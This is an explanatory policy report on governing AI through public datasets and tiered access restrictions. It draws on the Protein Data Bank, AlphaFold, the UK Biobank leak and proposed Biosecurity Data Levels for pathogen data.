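# Public data provision and access restriction as ways to govern advanced AI

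## What the two policies are and why data matters to AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn most of what they can do from data, so a government that pays for data, publishes it or withholds it has some influence over what they learn to do well. Two policies use that influence. Under public data provision, a government builds or buys datasets and offers them to users outside government, either freely or on conditions, hoping this will lead to useful AI. Under access restriction, it limits who may obtain the data, models and materials that make harmful uses easier.

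Biology has a clear example of each policy. Anyone can download the three-dimensional structures of proteins from the Protein Data Bank, a publicly funded archive, and developers used those structures to train AI that predicts how a protein folds. But a model trained on measurements of what makes a virus spread might help someone design a virus that spreads better. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues argue in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) that only vetted users should get such measurements, and that the most sensitive ones should stay inside a secure facility. Their proposal sorts pathogen data into five tiers, called Biosecurity Data Levels. It covers only newly created data and leaves the vast majority of biological data unrestricted. Jassi Pannu, a co-author, said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that the aim is for legitimate researchers to have the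 data without anyone posting it where anonymous visitors can take it.

Some experts doubt that anyone can draw such a line. The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that a neural network's predictions are hard to trace to particular features of its training data. Nobody can therefore identify in advance the few data points that teach a model about viral virulence and remove them while keeping those that help make a safe vaccine. The alternative is to exclude large swaths of data, which would hinder research. The proposed tiers avoid part of this objection because they sort whole categories of measurement, not single data points. But restricting whole categories could still hinder research, and Bloomfield and colleagues treat the tiers as hypotheses that need testing.

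### What a model gets from its data

An AI model is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training data is the set of examples used to set them. During training, a computer gives the model an example, compares the model's prediction with the right answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the next prediction more accurate. After enough rounds, the parameters capture many of the patterns in the examples. Developers trained Evo 2, a model of DNA, on about 9 trillion DNA base pairs from every domain of life, solely to predict the next DNA letter in a sequence. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, this training alone enabled the model to predict the effects of many genetic changes.

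The content of the data matters as well as the quantity. In *Data-Centric AI Governance*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) give the extreme example of a model with trillions of parameters that, trained only on Shakespeare, might never be able to reason about chemical weapons. They also compare two real systems that pick out objects in pictures. The one with 170 million parameters scored 81.7 on a standard test, while the one with 3 billion scored 73.4. The comparison shows that a law that defines risky AI by size alone can miss a small model that is very good at one thing, but it does not prove that data made the difference, because the systems also differ in design.

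AI depends on data more in biology than in some other fields. A program can improve at chess or Go without further data because the rules are fully known. The rules behind most of the biology at issue here are unknown, as the National Academies notes, so a model has to infer them from large datasets.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset. A hospital might fine-tune an image model on its own scans. Someone else might fine-tune a DNA model on data its developers left out. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect human cells, and the model performed worse on those viruses. Some of the scientists behind the Biosecurity Data Levels then fine-tuned it on sequences from human-infecting viruses, and its predictions about them improved. Models can also take in new data during use, when a user pastes a document into a prompt or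 connects a database, and a rule that covers only training would not apply to that data.

Two kinds of AI model come up repeatedly in this debate. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from broad collections of text, code and images and serve many tasks. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) defines biological AI models as those that learn from substantial quantities of biological data other than ordinary language: sequences, structures, images or functional data (measurements of what a sequence does). Many have one declared purpose. Scientists built EVEScape, for example, to predict which mutations let a virus escape the immune system. A funder can read that purpose in the grant application, whereas a chatbot's ability to suggest ideas for bioweapons emerges without anyone planning it. The distinction is useful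 but loose, since some models, such as Evo 2, are both biological and broad.

A model's weights are its trained parameters. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights and run or alter the model on their own machines. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and answers requests through its own servers, where it can refuse a user or change the rules later. Hanke and colleagues stress that once a developer releases the weights, it cannot take them back, add safeguards or see what people do with the model.

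Some scientists want to govern the data itself because others can fine-tune open-weight models after release. Some developers have chosen, out of caution, not to train on virus data. But if their models are open and the data is still online, a third party can fine-tune the models on it, as Axios reports, and the developers' caution achieves little.

### Why data is easy to share and hard to take back

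Economists call a good nonrival if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, contrast a kilogram of rice, which feeds somebody once, with a million labelled images or the human genome, which any number of firms can use at the same time. They work out the consequence in a simple model of firms whose products generate data:

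Y = D^η × ν

D = [αx + (1 − α)x̃N] × Y

Here Y is one firm's output, ν its workforce, D the data it can use, and η the importance of data. N is the number of firms. The firm may use a share x of its own data and a share x̃ of everyone else's, and α is the weight of its own data relative to theirs. Putting the second line into the first gives

Y = ([αx + (1 − α)x̃N]^η × ν)^(1/(1−η)).

If firms share nothing, x̃ is zero, so N drops out and each firm learns only from its own data. With ten firms, equal weights (α = ½) and full use of a firm's own data, the term in square brackets is 0.5 without sharing and 5.5 with complete sharing. Complete sharing therefore yields eleven times as much usable data per unit of output, without any extra data collection. How much this increase is worth depends on η.

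The economic case for public provision rests mainly on the fact that once somebody has paid for a dataset, every further user is nearly free, so keeping users out wastes the benefit they could have gained from it. Jones and Tonetti also show why firms may hoard data, since sharing it could help a rival replace them. They propose giving consumers ownership of the data about them and say little about governments as suppliers. Still, a free public dataset does for its users what complete sharing does in their model.

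By the same reasoning, restriction has drawbacks. In their model, a government that sharply limits data use to protect privacy can lose more than it gains. Restricting virus data has similar drawbacks, but the gains may outweigh them because the harm it is meant to prevent is a possible pandemic.

Data is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. Jones and Tonetti think data can be highly excludable, more so than ideas. Engineers take ideas with them when they change jobs, but an owner can encrypt a large dataset and monitor who opens it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, call data only partially excludable because it is so easy to copy. Both descriptions hold at different times, since an owner can exclude others only until a copy gets out.

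In April 2026, three vendors on an Alibaba shopping site in China were offering data from UK Biobank, a British charity that holds health data from volunteers, and one listing covered 500,000 people (Hallam, 2026, *UK: Health data listed for sale on Alibaba in China*). The charity requires researchers to work inside its own online platform. According to UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026), the people responsible had exported de-identified records from that platform in breach of contract, in one case after getting in through a registered researcher's account. Alibaba removed the listings, and according to UK Biobank's *A message to our participants*, the charity was advised that no sales had taken place. UK Biobank suspended the institutions involved, then temporarily suspended all access while it limited the size of files leaving the platform. Researchers had already put volunteers'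 data online by accident on dozens of occasions, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*.

Taking down a listing does not delete the seller's copy. A government can release a closed dataset later, but it cannot reliably restrict one that people have already downloaded. This is a reason to consider a release more carefully than a delay, though a delay also does harm if the data would have helped to make a vaccine.

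### From open download to a secure facility

A provider can share a dataset and restrict access to it at the same time. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways of sharing health data into open access, controlled access and access inside an enclave. Treating registration as a separate step gives four ways.

| Condition of access | What the user does | Where the analysis happens | Example |
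|---|---|---|---|
| Open download | Clicks, and accepts a licence if there is one | User's own computers | OpenNeuro (brain scans) |
| Registration | Proves identity and agrees to terms | User's own computers | AI-READI (diabetes data) |
| Case-by-case approval | Applies to a committee | User's own computers | dbGaP (US genetic data) |
| Secure facility | Gains approval, then works inside | Provider's computers | *All of Us* (US health data) |

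Hallaj and colleagues report that openness falls steadily along this range while protection and long-term cost rise. Committees are slow and can exclude people without the backing of a trusted institution. Secure facilities, which many researchers call trusted research environments, may also have to supply the computing power.

However, the table treats two decisions as one: how closely to check users, and whether to let them hold a copy of the data. The National Academies describes two systems run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that make these decisions in nearly opposite ways. At dbGaP, a committee made up only of federal employees reviews every request, even a second one from the same scientist, and dbGaP has no workbench of its own for analysing the data. *All of Us* mainly checks credentials. The user's institution signs a contract, and the user takes training, passes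 an exam and accepts a code of conduct. *All of Us* does not require a new committee review for each study, but users may not take any individual's records out of the system.

The *All of Us* rule that most constrains AI developers is its ban on removing models. Researchers may train a model inside the programme's workbench but may not take it out, because the programme fears losing control of the data. That concern is reasonable, since large models memorise parts of their training data, as Gupta and colleagues note. But a developer who cannot remove the model cannot use it elsewhere, and the National Academies doubts that the arrangement suits biological training data in general.

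AI-READI, an NIH-funded project on type 2 diabetes, both provides data publicly and restricts access to some of it. Its public set leaves out genetic sequences, health records, medications, sex, race and postal codes, and may be used only for diabetes research. Its controlled set contains everything the project collected, and users who sign an agreement may use it for any approved purpose. The project's download platform verifies each user's identity, publishes the user's name and stated purpose, and marks each file so that a leaked copy can be traced to whoever downloaded it. By April 2025, the platform had recorded 422 instances of access.

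Governments can also supply data in other ways. *The Role of Government as a Provider of Data for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists contracts and partnerships with companies alongside open release. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* (Aveggio, Carter and colleagues, 2026) argues that tiered sharing can serve both research and security by opening low-risk data to everyone and limiting dual-use data, which helps both beneficial and harmful work, to legitimate users. The paper acknowledges that the careful curation that makes data useful for vaccines also makes it more useful for misuse. It proposes a design for such systems but does not test whether one delivers both benefits.

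### Four places to limit access

Data is the earliest point at which a government can step in. The second is the model, whose developer can keep the weights closed or release them only to people it has checked. The third is the tool, meaning the website or software through which people use a model. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) reports that a January 2026 framework from the biosecurity programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, would set access to each biological AI tool by its level of risk. The last is physical material. A biological design has to be built before it can infect anyone, and a person who wants to build it may need to order DNA from a company that makes it. These companies can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes that they also screen for what a sequence does.

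Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that developers can release a model with less worry if the data needed to fine-tune it for harm stays under control. They favour data controls partly because computing power and coding skill are now widespread, while producing good biological data is still expensive and takes expertise.

Whether these two policies are worth adopting depends on the answers to three questions. Does public data bring the benefits that governments pay for? Does restricting access prevent harm, or can a determined person gain the same ability another way? And when a government gives away data that companies would otherwise buy or collect themselves, who makes money from it: new firms, established data sellers, or the few companies with enough computing power to use all of it?

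## How a publicly built dataset becomes a useful AI system

The strongest evidence that public data can lead to useful AI comes from the Protein Data Bank. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained AlphaFold 2 on the protein structures in this archive, and in 2020 it predicted protein shapes far more accurately than any rival. Over the archive's 49 years, people had chosen something worth predicting, decided what to measure, agreed on a file format, paid for experiments, checked the results, and hosted, licensed and maintained the collection. A project can fail at any of these steps, and the Protein Data Bank had trouble with several.

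### Choosing a problem and a measurement

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that helps determine what the protein does. Biologists know the order of the amino acids in billions of proteins, but *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced AlphaFold 2, reports that working out a single shape can take months or years of laboratory work. Shape was a good thing to predict because amino acid sequences were plentiful, shapes were valuable but hard to obtain, and an experiment could show whether a prediction was right.

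*The data universe of structural biology* (Berman, Vallat and Lawson, 2020) traces the archive to informal meetings in the 1960s, when interest in predicting how proteins fold was already growing. In June 1971 Walter Hamilton offered to set it up at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, and it began with seven structures. Each entry gave the positions of a protein's atoms. The early entries all came from X-ray crystallography, in which researchers grow a crystal of the protein, pass X-rays through it and calculate the atoms' positions from how the rays scatter. Two competent laboratories studying the same crystal should get nearly the same positions, so results from hundreds of laboratories could go into one collection.

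Governments often start with records they already hold. According to the UK Government's *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* (2026), departments have often collected data to run services or meet reporting rules, with less thought for later reuse. Totals and averages suit a dashboard, but they lack the detail that a model learns from, and a department cannot recover that detail if it kept only the summaries.

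### Getting scientists to share, in one format

At first, depositing structures was voluntary. Tom Koetzle, who took over the archive after Hamilton died in 1973, wrote to crystallographers to tell them it existed. Depositing a structure took extra work and might help a competitor, so many scientists had little reason to do it. In the 1980s, Fred Richards collected almost 200 signatures on a petition to make deposition a condition of publication.

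The International Union of Crystallography (IUCr) published guidelines in 1989 that asked authors to deposit their data when their article appeared. Authors could still delay the release of coordinates by up to a year, and of structure factors, the processed X-ray measurements behind the coordinates, by up to four. By the early 1990s most journals required proof of deposition, according to the IUCr, and at least one funder, the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences, had adopted the guidelines. The rule had force because scientists need publications and grants. *Timely deposition of macromolecular structures is necessary for peer review* (Joosten, Soueidan and colleagues, 2013) reports that 99.8% of the crystal structures submitted in 2011–2013 came with both the model and the experimental data.

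The file format caused a longer fight. The original format copied the 80-column punched card, which limited how many atoms fitted in a file, so depositors had to split large structures. In the 1990s a committee designed a more flexible replacement, called mmCIF. Berman and colleagues report that users strongly resisted it because people could read the old format by eye and hundreds of programs depended on it. Software developers agreed to switch only in 2011, and the new format became compulsory for X-ray structures in 2019. A better standard is little use until people's software supports it, and for decades the field did well enough with a poor format that everybody used.

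### Paying, checking and maintaining

Burley, Berman and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Protein Data Bank* that replacing an average structure would cost $100,000. For the roughly 192,000 structures in the archive in mid-2022, that comes to nearly $20 billion. This figure measures the cost of doing the work again, not the value of the data. Most of the money spent on these structures paid for research that scientists wanted to do anyway, and the deposition rules turned their results into a shared collection without any government ever approving a $20 billion dataset.

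Governments also paid for the synchrotrons, the large particle accelerators that supplied X-rays for about 85% of the crystal structures. Those run by the US Department of Energy contributed about 41% of the world total. Berman and Burley (2025), in *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, put the cost of preserving the data at about 1% of the cost of determining the structures.

Checking was weak for a long time. Early curators looked at the format, geometry and chemistry of each entry, but depositors did not have to supply the structure factors, so curators often could not compare a structure with the measurements behind it. The archive did not make structure factors mandatory until 2008, 37 years after its founding. Suspected fraud in some entries added to the pressure for better checks, and an expert task force then tested all of the archive's structures, which numbered about 70,000 at the time. New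 entries now come with a report that ranks their quality against the rest of the archive.

The licence lets anyone use the data free of charge for any purpose. Many government datasets lack such clear terms. Officials told the UK Government's researchers that uncertainty over ownership, licensing and data protection law was a serious obstacle.

Maintaining the archive depends on steady funding. The US government has funded it continuously since 1971, most recently with a five-year renewal in 2024, according to *Updated resources for exploring experimentally-determined PDB structures and Computed Structure Models*. The archive still does not suit every use. Its original design makes it hard to search all the structures for, say, a particular angle between atoms, according to *Reformulation of the protein databank for real-time search of geometrical attributes*.

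### The blind test

Developers can overestimate how good their own models are, so the field needed a fair test. CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction, provides one every two years. Its organisers find proteins whose structures laboratories have recently solved but not yet made public, so no team can have trained on the answers. Teams receive the amino acid sequences and submit predicted structures, which assessors compare with the experimental ones.

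One measure of error is the root-mean-square deviation:

RMSD = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n]

Each d is the distance between the predicted and measured positions of one amino acid's central carbon atom, after the assessor lays one structure over the other as closely as possible, and n is the number of amino acids counted. Jumper and colleagues leave out the worst-fitting 5% of amino acids. By this measure, AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms at CASP14 in 2020, against 2.8 for the next best method. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

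The system was also accurate outside the competition, with a median error of 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 protein chains that entered the archive after the training cut-off and had no close relative in the training data.

### What the data, the algorithm and the computing each contributed

AlphaFold 2 starts with a protein's amino acid sequence and searches public databases for related sequences, mostly from other species. It aligns these to find positions that tend to change together, which are often in contact in the folded protein. The network keeps one table for the related sequences and another for every pair of amino acids, and uses each to update the other. It also compares pairs in groups of three, because the distances between any three points must form a triangle. A final stage converts the tables into atomic coordinates, which the network feeds back in and refines. The known structures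 used to train the network came from the Protein Data Bank.

Accuracy depended on the sequence databases as well as the structures. It fell by less than one point on a 100-point scale when the developers removed either of two large sequence collections, but by 6.1 points when they removed both. The developers also had an early version of the model predict structures for about 350,000 other sequences, kept the most confident predictions and trained the final model on a mixture of these and real structures. This improved accuracy considerably, though the model did well without it.

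Good evidence suggests that the algorithm made a large difference. Every experimental structure in AlphaFold 2's training set was public by 30 April 2018, so a rival with the same design could have trained it on those structures two years before AlphaFold 2 appeared. The first AlphaFold, which had a different design, won CASP13 in 2018. It produced accurate structures for 24 of the 43 hardest targets, according to *A Review of Deep Learning Methods for Antibodies*.

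Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, rebuilt AlphaFold 2 in a form that others could train, confirmed that it matched the original, and retrained it on smaller and smaller samples of the roughly 132,000 structures. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the model scored 0.83 when trained on the full set and just over 0.81 when trained on a random sample of 10,000 protein chains, less than 8% of the data. Even with 1,000 chains it scored 0.64, slightly above the first AlphaFold's median of 0.62 at CASP13, although the two scores come from different test proteins.

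These results don't show that 1,000 structures would have been enough from the start. Each chain in the small samples still came with its related sequences from the full databases. The samples were also drawn at random from a large and varied archive, and variety mattered a great deal. A model trained on about 6,400 chains from only a tenth of the known fold types did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains chosen at random. DeepMind also had the whole archive to learn from and a series of blind tests to aim at when it designed the algorithm, and someone with only 1,000 structures might never have found that design.

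Gaps in the training data also limit what a model can do. Some proteins can take more than one shape. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* recounts that Bryant and Noé retrained the AlphaFold 2 design without these alternative shapes. The retrained model predicted 57% of the missing shapes correctly, but it consistently failed on proteins that switch between very different folds.

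Computing was the smallest of the three obstacles, at least for a company such as Google. DeepMind used 128 cores of Google's own AI processors for about 11 days. *ScaleFold* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2024) has since cut the main stage of training from seven days to 10 hours, but it uses as many as 2,080 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so it may not save money.

Preparing the data was a less visible barrier. Aligning related sequences for the whole training set took millions of processor hours, according to *Advances in AI for Protein Structure Prediction*. DeepMind released the finished model but not its training code or prepared alignments, so for a time no one else could retrain AlphaFold 2 for new tasks, even though the underlying data was free. Ahdritz and colleagues removed that barrier by publishing their code and a replacement for the alignments.

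### Why the success is hard to repeat

Protein structure prediction had advantages that few fields share. Scientists were already producing the measurements for their own research, and journals could require them to share the results. Most entries recorded the same kind of result in the same units. Evolution had produced billions of related sequences that hold clues to a protein's structure, and CASP gave researchers the same target.

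A hospital record contains what staff needed to treat a patient or run a service, and another hospital may record the same illness differently. The National Health Service (NHS) told the UK Government that it works across fragmented data standards, with more than 50 systems for managing contacts and 190 services for authorising users. It also said that what counts as good data depends on the use. A developer can still build a useful AI system from such records, but must first define the right answer, and another developer may define it differently.

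Good standards are not enough either. The archive that stores protein structures also stores structures of RNA, a molecule that, among other things, carries genetic instructions inside cells. But it held only 1,664 RNA structures when Ahdritz and colleagues wrote.

### Two accounts of what needs funding

DeBenedictis, Andrew and Kelly (2025), in *Kickstarting Collaborative, AI-Ready Datasets in the Life Sciences with Government-funded Projects*, argue that science need not wait another 50 years for a dataset of this kind. Their proposal, published by the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, has five steps:

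1. Experts from several fields choose a dataset that could train a valuable model, and set quality standards.
2. They develop a method of measurement and find out what each data point will cost.
3. Automated laboratories adopt the method and earn certification by meeting the standards.
4. Scientists in universities and companies request measurements, which the government subsidises.
5. A host publishes the data and maintains it permanently, with security measures.

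Grants of $1–5 million would pay for the first two steps, and grants of $10–50 million for collecting and releasing the data. The government would also pay some researchers in instalments as they deposit data. If immediate release would prevent scientists from getting a patent, they could keep the data private for one or two years. The IUCr allowed a similar delay in 1989, but it began at publication, so a scientist who never published never had to share. Under the new proposal, the delay could begin when a laboratory collects the data.

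The plan addresses weaknesses in how the Protein Data Bank grew, above all the decades it took to agree on standards and checks. Its budget is doubtful, because $50 million would buy only 500 protein structures at $100,000 each. The proposal can work only for measurements that machines can make far more cheaply, so it matters that the first grants would test the cost before anyone commits to the second. Experience so far is limited to small projects, which the proposal itself calls only selectively successful.

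The UK Government's guidelines, published in January 2026, mostly concern data that departments already have. They group the work under four headings: technical formats, the quality of the data and its documentation, organisation, and legal and ethical compliance. This means paying someone to take responsibility for each dataset, monitor its errors, record where it came from, answer users' questions and keep old versions so that a developer can reconstruct a training set exactly. Legal work can take longest, and one team at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology spent more than a year aligning different departments' privacy notices before it could start using AI to analyse public consultations.

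Much of this advice matches the history of the Protein Data Bank, but the evidence behind it is thin. The action plan draws on seven interviews and a scan of 12 organisations. Technology suppliers reviewed the draft, and the acknowledgements include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Databricks, which all sell data platforms. The guidelines' examples mostly describe good practice in departments rather than AI systems that improved because of it.

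### Four ways to supply the data

Once a dataset exists, a government has to decide how to give developers access to it. *The Role of Government as a Provider of Data for Artificial Intelligence*, by experts of the Global Partnership on AI, an international body, distinguishes four models for doing so.

| Model | How developers get the data | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open data | Anyone downloads it | Government data portals | Unsuitable for personal data |
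| Stewardship | An intermediary manages access for the people or bodies the data comes from | Taiwan's Health Passbook | Depends on people taking part |
| Public-private partnership | Government and chosen companies exchange data | Norway's tax authority and its banks | Can favour the chosen companies |
| Contract | One developer receives data on agreed terms | The NHS and DeepMind | Depends on the terms and on who checks them |

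The categories overlap, since a partnership usually also needs a contract. In Taiwan, citizens use an app to send their health records to other apps that the government has vetted. Few people signed up at first, partly because logging in was difficult. Use became widespread only when the app added mask purchases and vaccination records during the COVID-19 pandemic. This kind of stewardship respects people's choices but may produce a small or unrepresentative dataset.

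A contract can deliver a large dataset quickly, but the NHS agreement with DeepMind shows what can go wrong. On 30 September 2015 the Royal Free, an NHS trust in London, agreed to let DeepMind process about 1.6 million partial patient records, according to Inside Privacy's *UK Hospital DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply with UK Data Protection Law*. The records, which identified patients and covered five years, were for testing Streams, an app that would alert staff to acute kidney injury. Yet they included former patients and people who had no such injury. The public learned how much data DeepMind had received only when *New Scientist* investigated in 2016.

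The trust and DeepMind said they could assume that patients consented because they were providing direct care. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, ruled against the trust in July 2017. One failing listed in the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) is that the trust had not adequately told patients about the test. *The Role of Government as a Provider of Data for Artificial Intelligence* adds that the agreement did not stop DeepMind from using the records for other purposes, and that neither side sought approval from the relevant regulators. The trust had relied on a self-assessment of the computer systems' security, which could not show whether DeepMind needed all those records.

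The ICO imposed no fine. It let Streams keep using the data but asked the trust to sign a commitment to change its practices, as A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* explains. An independent review concluded that DeepMind had not broken the law, because it was processing the data on the trust's behalf, according to IAPP's *UK ICO rules NHS AI deal violates data protection law*. Legal responsibility therefore lay with the trust, the public body that supplied the records. Later agreements between DeepMind and other parts of the NHS, including Moorfields Eye Hospital, paid much more attention to consent and ethics, so the problem was more the terms of this contract than the use of a contract.

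## How tiered access to sensitive data works

No regulator checked beforehand whether DeepMind's app needed all the records the Royal Free supplied. Tiered access settles much of that question before anyone applies, because the data provider sorts its data by how much harm misuse could do and checks users more strictly as the possible harm grows. Genetics archives have worked this way for years to protect the people whose DNA they hold. Bloomfield and colleagues want to extend the method to data on viruses, where a mistake could hurt people who never gave a sample.

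### From Asilomar to five tiers

In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The NIH based its rules for such experiments on their statement, which also influenced the biosafety levels that laboratories still use to decide how to contain a microbe. An anniversary summit in February 2025 ended without a joint statement, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. Participants spent the next three months drafting separate statements, and the organisers published the 27 that at least 10% of attendees had endorsed.

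One of the 27 statements concerns AI. The working group on data access had discussed Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers left out data on viruses that infect humans. Rice University reports that within a month of the model's publication, a user put the virus data back in and posted the altered model on GitHub. The AI statement suggests sorting models into "data access levels" by risk, with the caveat that levels alone would not be enough. In the statement's abstract, *3.1 Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology*, Bromberg lists tiered access among the possible safeguards and warns that many of them do not exist yet or lack adequate testing.

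The Biosecurity Data Levels grew out of this meeting. Bloomfield and colleagues write that more than 100 researchers there endorsed data controls to keep AI from aiding bioweapons, and they offer the tiers as a way to design such controls. The Asilomar endorsement supports controls in general, while a much smaller group set the boundaries between the tiers. Axios and Iraola Iribarren (2026), in *Experts warn open access bio-data could help AI design dangerous pathogens*, overstated the agreement by reporting that the 100 researchers had backed the new framework itself.

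| Tier | New data it covers | Condition of access | Examples of added security |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Registration | Access logs, limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Proof of identity | Hardware keys, hidden marks that identify a leaked copy |
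| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread | Approval of the planned use | Work inside a secure facility, decoy records |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous than its natural form | Advance screening | Facial recognition, a full record of the data's origin |

The names resemble those of the biosafety levels, but a laboratory's biosafety level does not determine the tier of the data it produces. A version of the proposal appeared in *Science* in February 2026. According to the summary in *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), the government would also review what leaves the top tier and strictly control any resulting models.

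BDL-1 covers new genomes from almost any virus that does not infect bacteria, so many laboratories that never study how viruses spread would have to use managed access. Registering is a small burden, but a limit on bulk downloads could hinder anyone who compares thousands of genomes. The World Health Organization considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial for detecting epidemics and tracking drug resistance, according to *Responsible AI in biotechnology*. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the limits for a pathogen causing a major outbreak, a case that *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines.

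### Why limit only new data

The proposal does not restrict data that is already public, because nobody could withdraw it. The genome of the smallpox virus, for instance, is online. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, says in *Bioinfohazards*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that removing such material from the internet would be impossible and probably not worth attempting.

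She thinks there is still time to act because the most worrying data mostly doesn't exist yet. Genetic sequences are plentiful. GenBank, a public American archive, holds more than 40 petabytes of them, much of it raw and with no record of what the sequences do, whereas the Protein Data Bank would fit on a thumb drive. Functional data, which links a sequence to its effects, is harder to produce because it requires experiments and skilled people. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, name the lack of it as a current barrier to more capable models. The shortage extends well beyond viruses. Good datasets are scarce outside a few areas, such as protein sequences and structures, according to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of the National Academies' chapter on data.

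Several funders are now trying to end that shortage. Pannu points to the US government's Genesis Mission, which aims to train AI on huge scientific datasets, to the OpenAI Foundation's promise to spend billions on data, and to the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub. Automated laboratories that researchers can rent and run remotely may also make experiments cheaper. If one of these efforts measured pandemic viruses on a large scale and posted the results openly, it would create another dataset that no one could withdraw.

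The argument assumes that developers need functional data to build models with dangerous abilities, and they may not. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will thrive. If enough sequence data can make up for missing experiments, they would have to redraw the tiers, because the strictest ones would guard data that a developer could do without. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* also cites experts who doubt that withholding pathogen data would do much to limit dangerous abilities, since design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. BlueDot's *Build biological data access controls* argues that controls could cause a meaningful delay but that nobody is doing the work to confirm it. There has been some progress since. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK's AI Security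 Institute (AISI), found that leaving data out of training weakened the targeted abilities, though further training could restore them.

Pannu argues in her interview with Axios that people have repeatedly failed to predict what AI will be able to do, so it is worth guarding against the worst case without knowing when it might come. That is a good reason to take precautions that impose little burden. Whether it justifies more burdensome ones depends on how many scientists they would affect. She guesses that about 99% of biological data would stay fully open and that the two strictest tiers would affect perhaps dozens of laboratories, or fewer, some of which probably limit access informally already. She says these are guesses because nobody tracks such datasets, and it is especially hard to find out what private laboratories hold.

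The 99% of biological data that would stay open is also a poor measure of the burden of restriction, because most biological data by volume is unlabelled sequence, while the restricted 1% would include many of the measurements that vaccine designers most want.

### One researcher's route

Suppose Elena, a university virologist, wants to train a model that predicts which variants of a respiratory virus will escape current vaccines. She needs new measurements of how well antibodies work against each variant. These would help a vaccine designer but could also help someone trying to defeat a vaccine, so they would probably fall under BDL-3. She would then have to work in a trusted research environment, where approved users bring their code to the data and only checked results leave. Operators of these environments usually organise their checks under the Five Safes: people, projects, data, settings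 and outputs.

**People.** The facility first has to know who Elena is. *Know your scientist* proposes that researchers who want to use biological AI tools apply through their home institution, which confirms their identity and role and vouches for the planned use. The host keeps a list of institutions it trusts. The same method could work for data. Elena's university can vouch for her easily because it employs her and has a biosafety committee. A start-up with six employees may have no such committee and might need sponsorship from an established institution, perhaps a competitor. Once approved, Elena signs an agreement that limits her to public-interest work, may have to take biosecurity training, and logs in with a physical security key.

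**Projects.** Next, Elena explains which model she wants to build, with which data and for what purpose. Software could score the application's risk based on her record and on how closely the sequences resemble controlled ones, and send high-risk applications to a human reviewer. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a system with many false alarms would block legitimate work. Dishonest applicants are a harder problem. Someone designing a pathogen to evade a vaccine could submit Elena's application word for word, because both projects need the same model. The project review therefore depends heavily on the earlier check of the person.

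**Data.** The facility gives Elena only the variables her project needs. Where it can, it gives her features calculated from the sequences, such as counts of short stretches of genetic code, instead of the sequences themselves. This works better for a statistician than for Elena, because an AI model often learns from exactly the detail that a summary leaves out.

**Settings.** Elena works on an isolated virtual machine that accepts no incoming internet connections and runs only approved software. OpenSAFELY, an English health records platform set up in 2020, is stricter because researchers send it their code and never see the private records. Some facilities also publish a log of every job run on real data, so outsiders can see how people use the data.

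While a researcher works, software looks for odd behaviour, such as a sudden rise in the amount of data she opens or a login from an unexpected country. The facility may plant decoy records that no honest project should need and set an alarm to go off if she opens one. It may also record how she types and moves her cursor, to detect an impostor using her account. Many of these tools are not ready. A typing profile takes months to build, and there are no good records of normal use to help the alarms identify odd behaviour. If a decoy is carelessly designed, a researcher could mistake it for real data and use it in vaccine research, for example. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that it might prove impossible to build hardware that hides sensitive data even from the person analysing it.

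Before a researcher can take any outputs away, a person inspects them. In a health data facility, the inspector looks for results that could identify a patient. With virus data, the inspector would also look for dangerous sequences, laboratory instructions and advice on improving a virus. The researcher could probably take overall accuracy scores and summary statistics. The leaks from UK Biobank's platform show that this step needs a technical barrier as well as a signed agreement.

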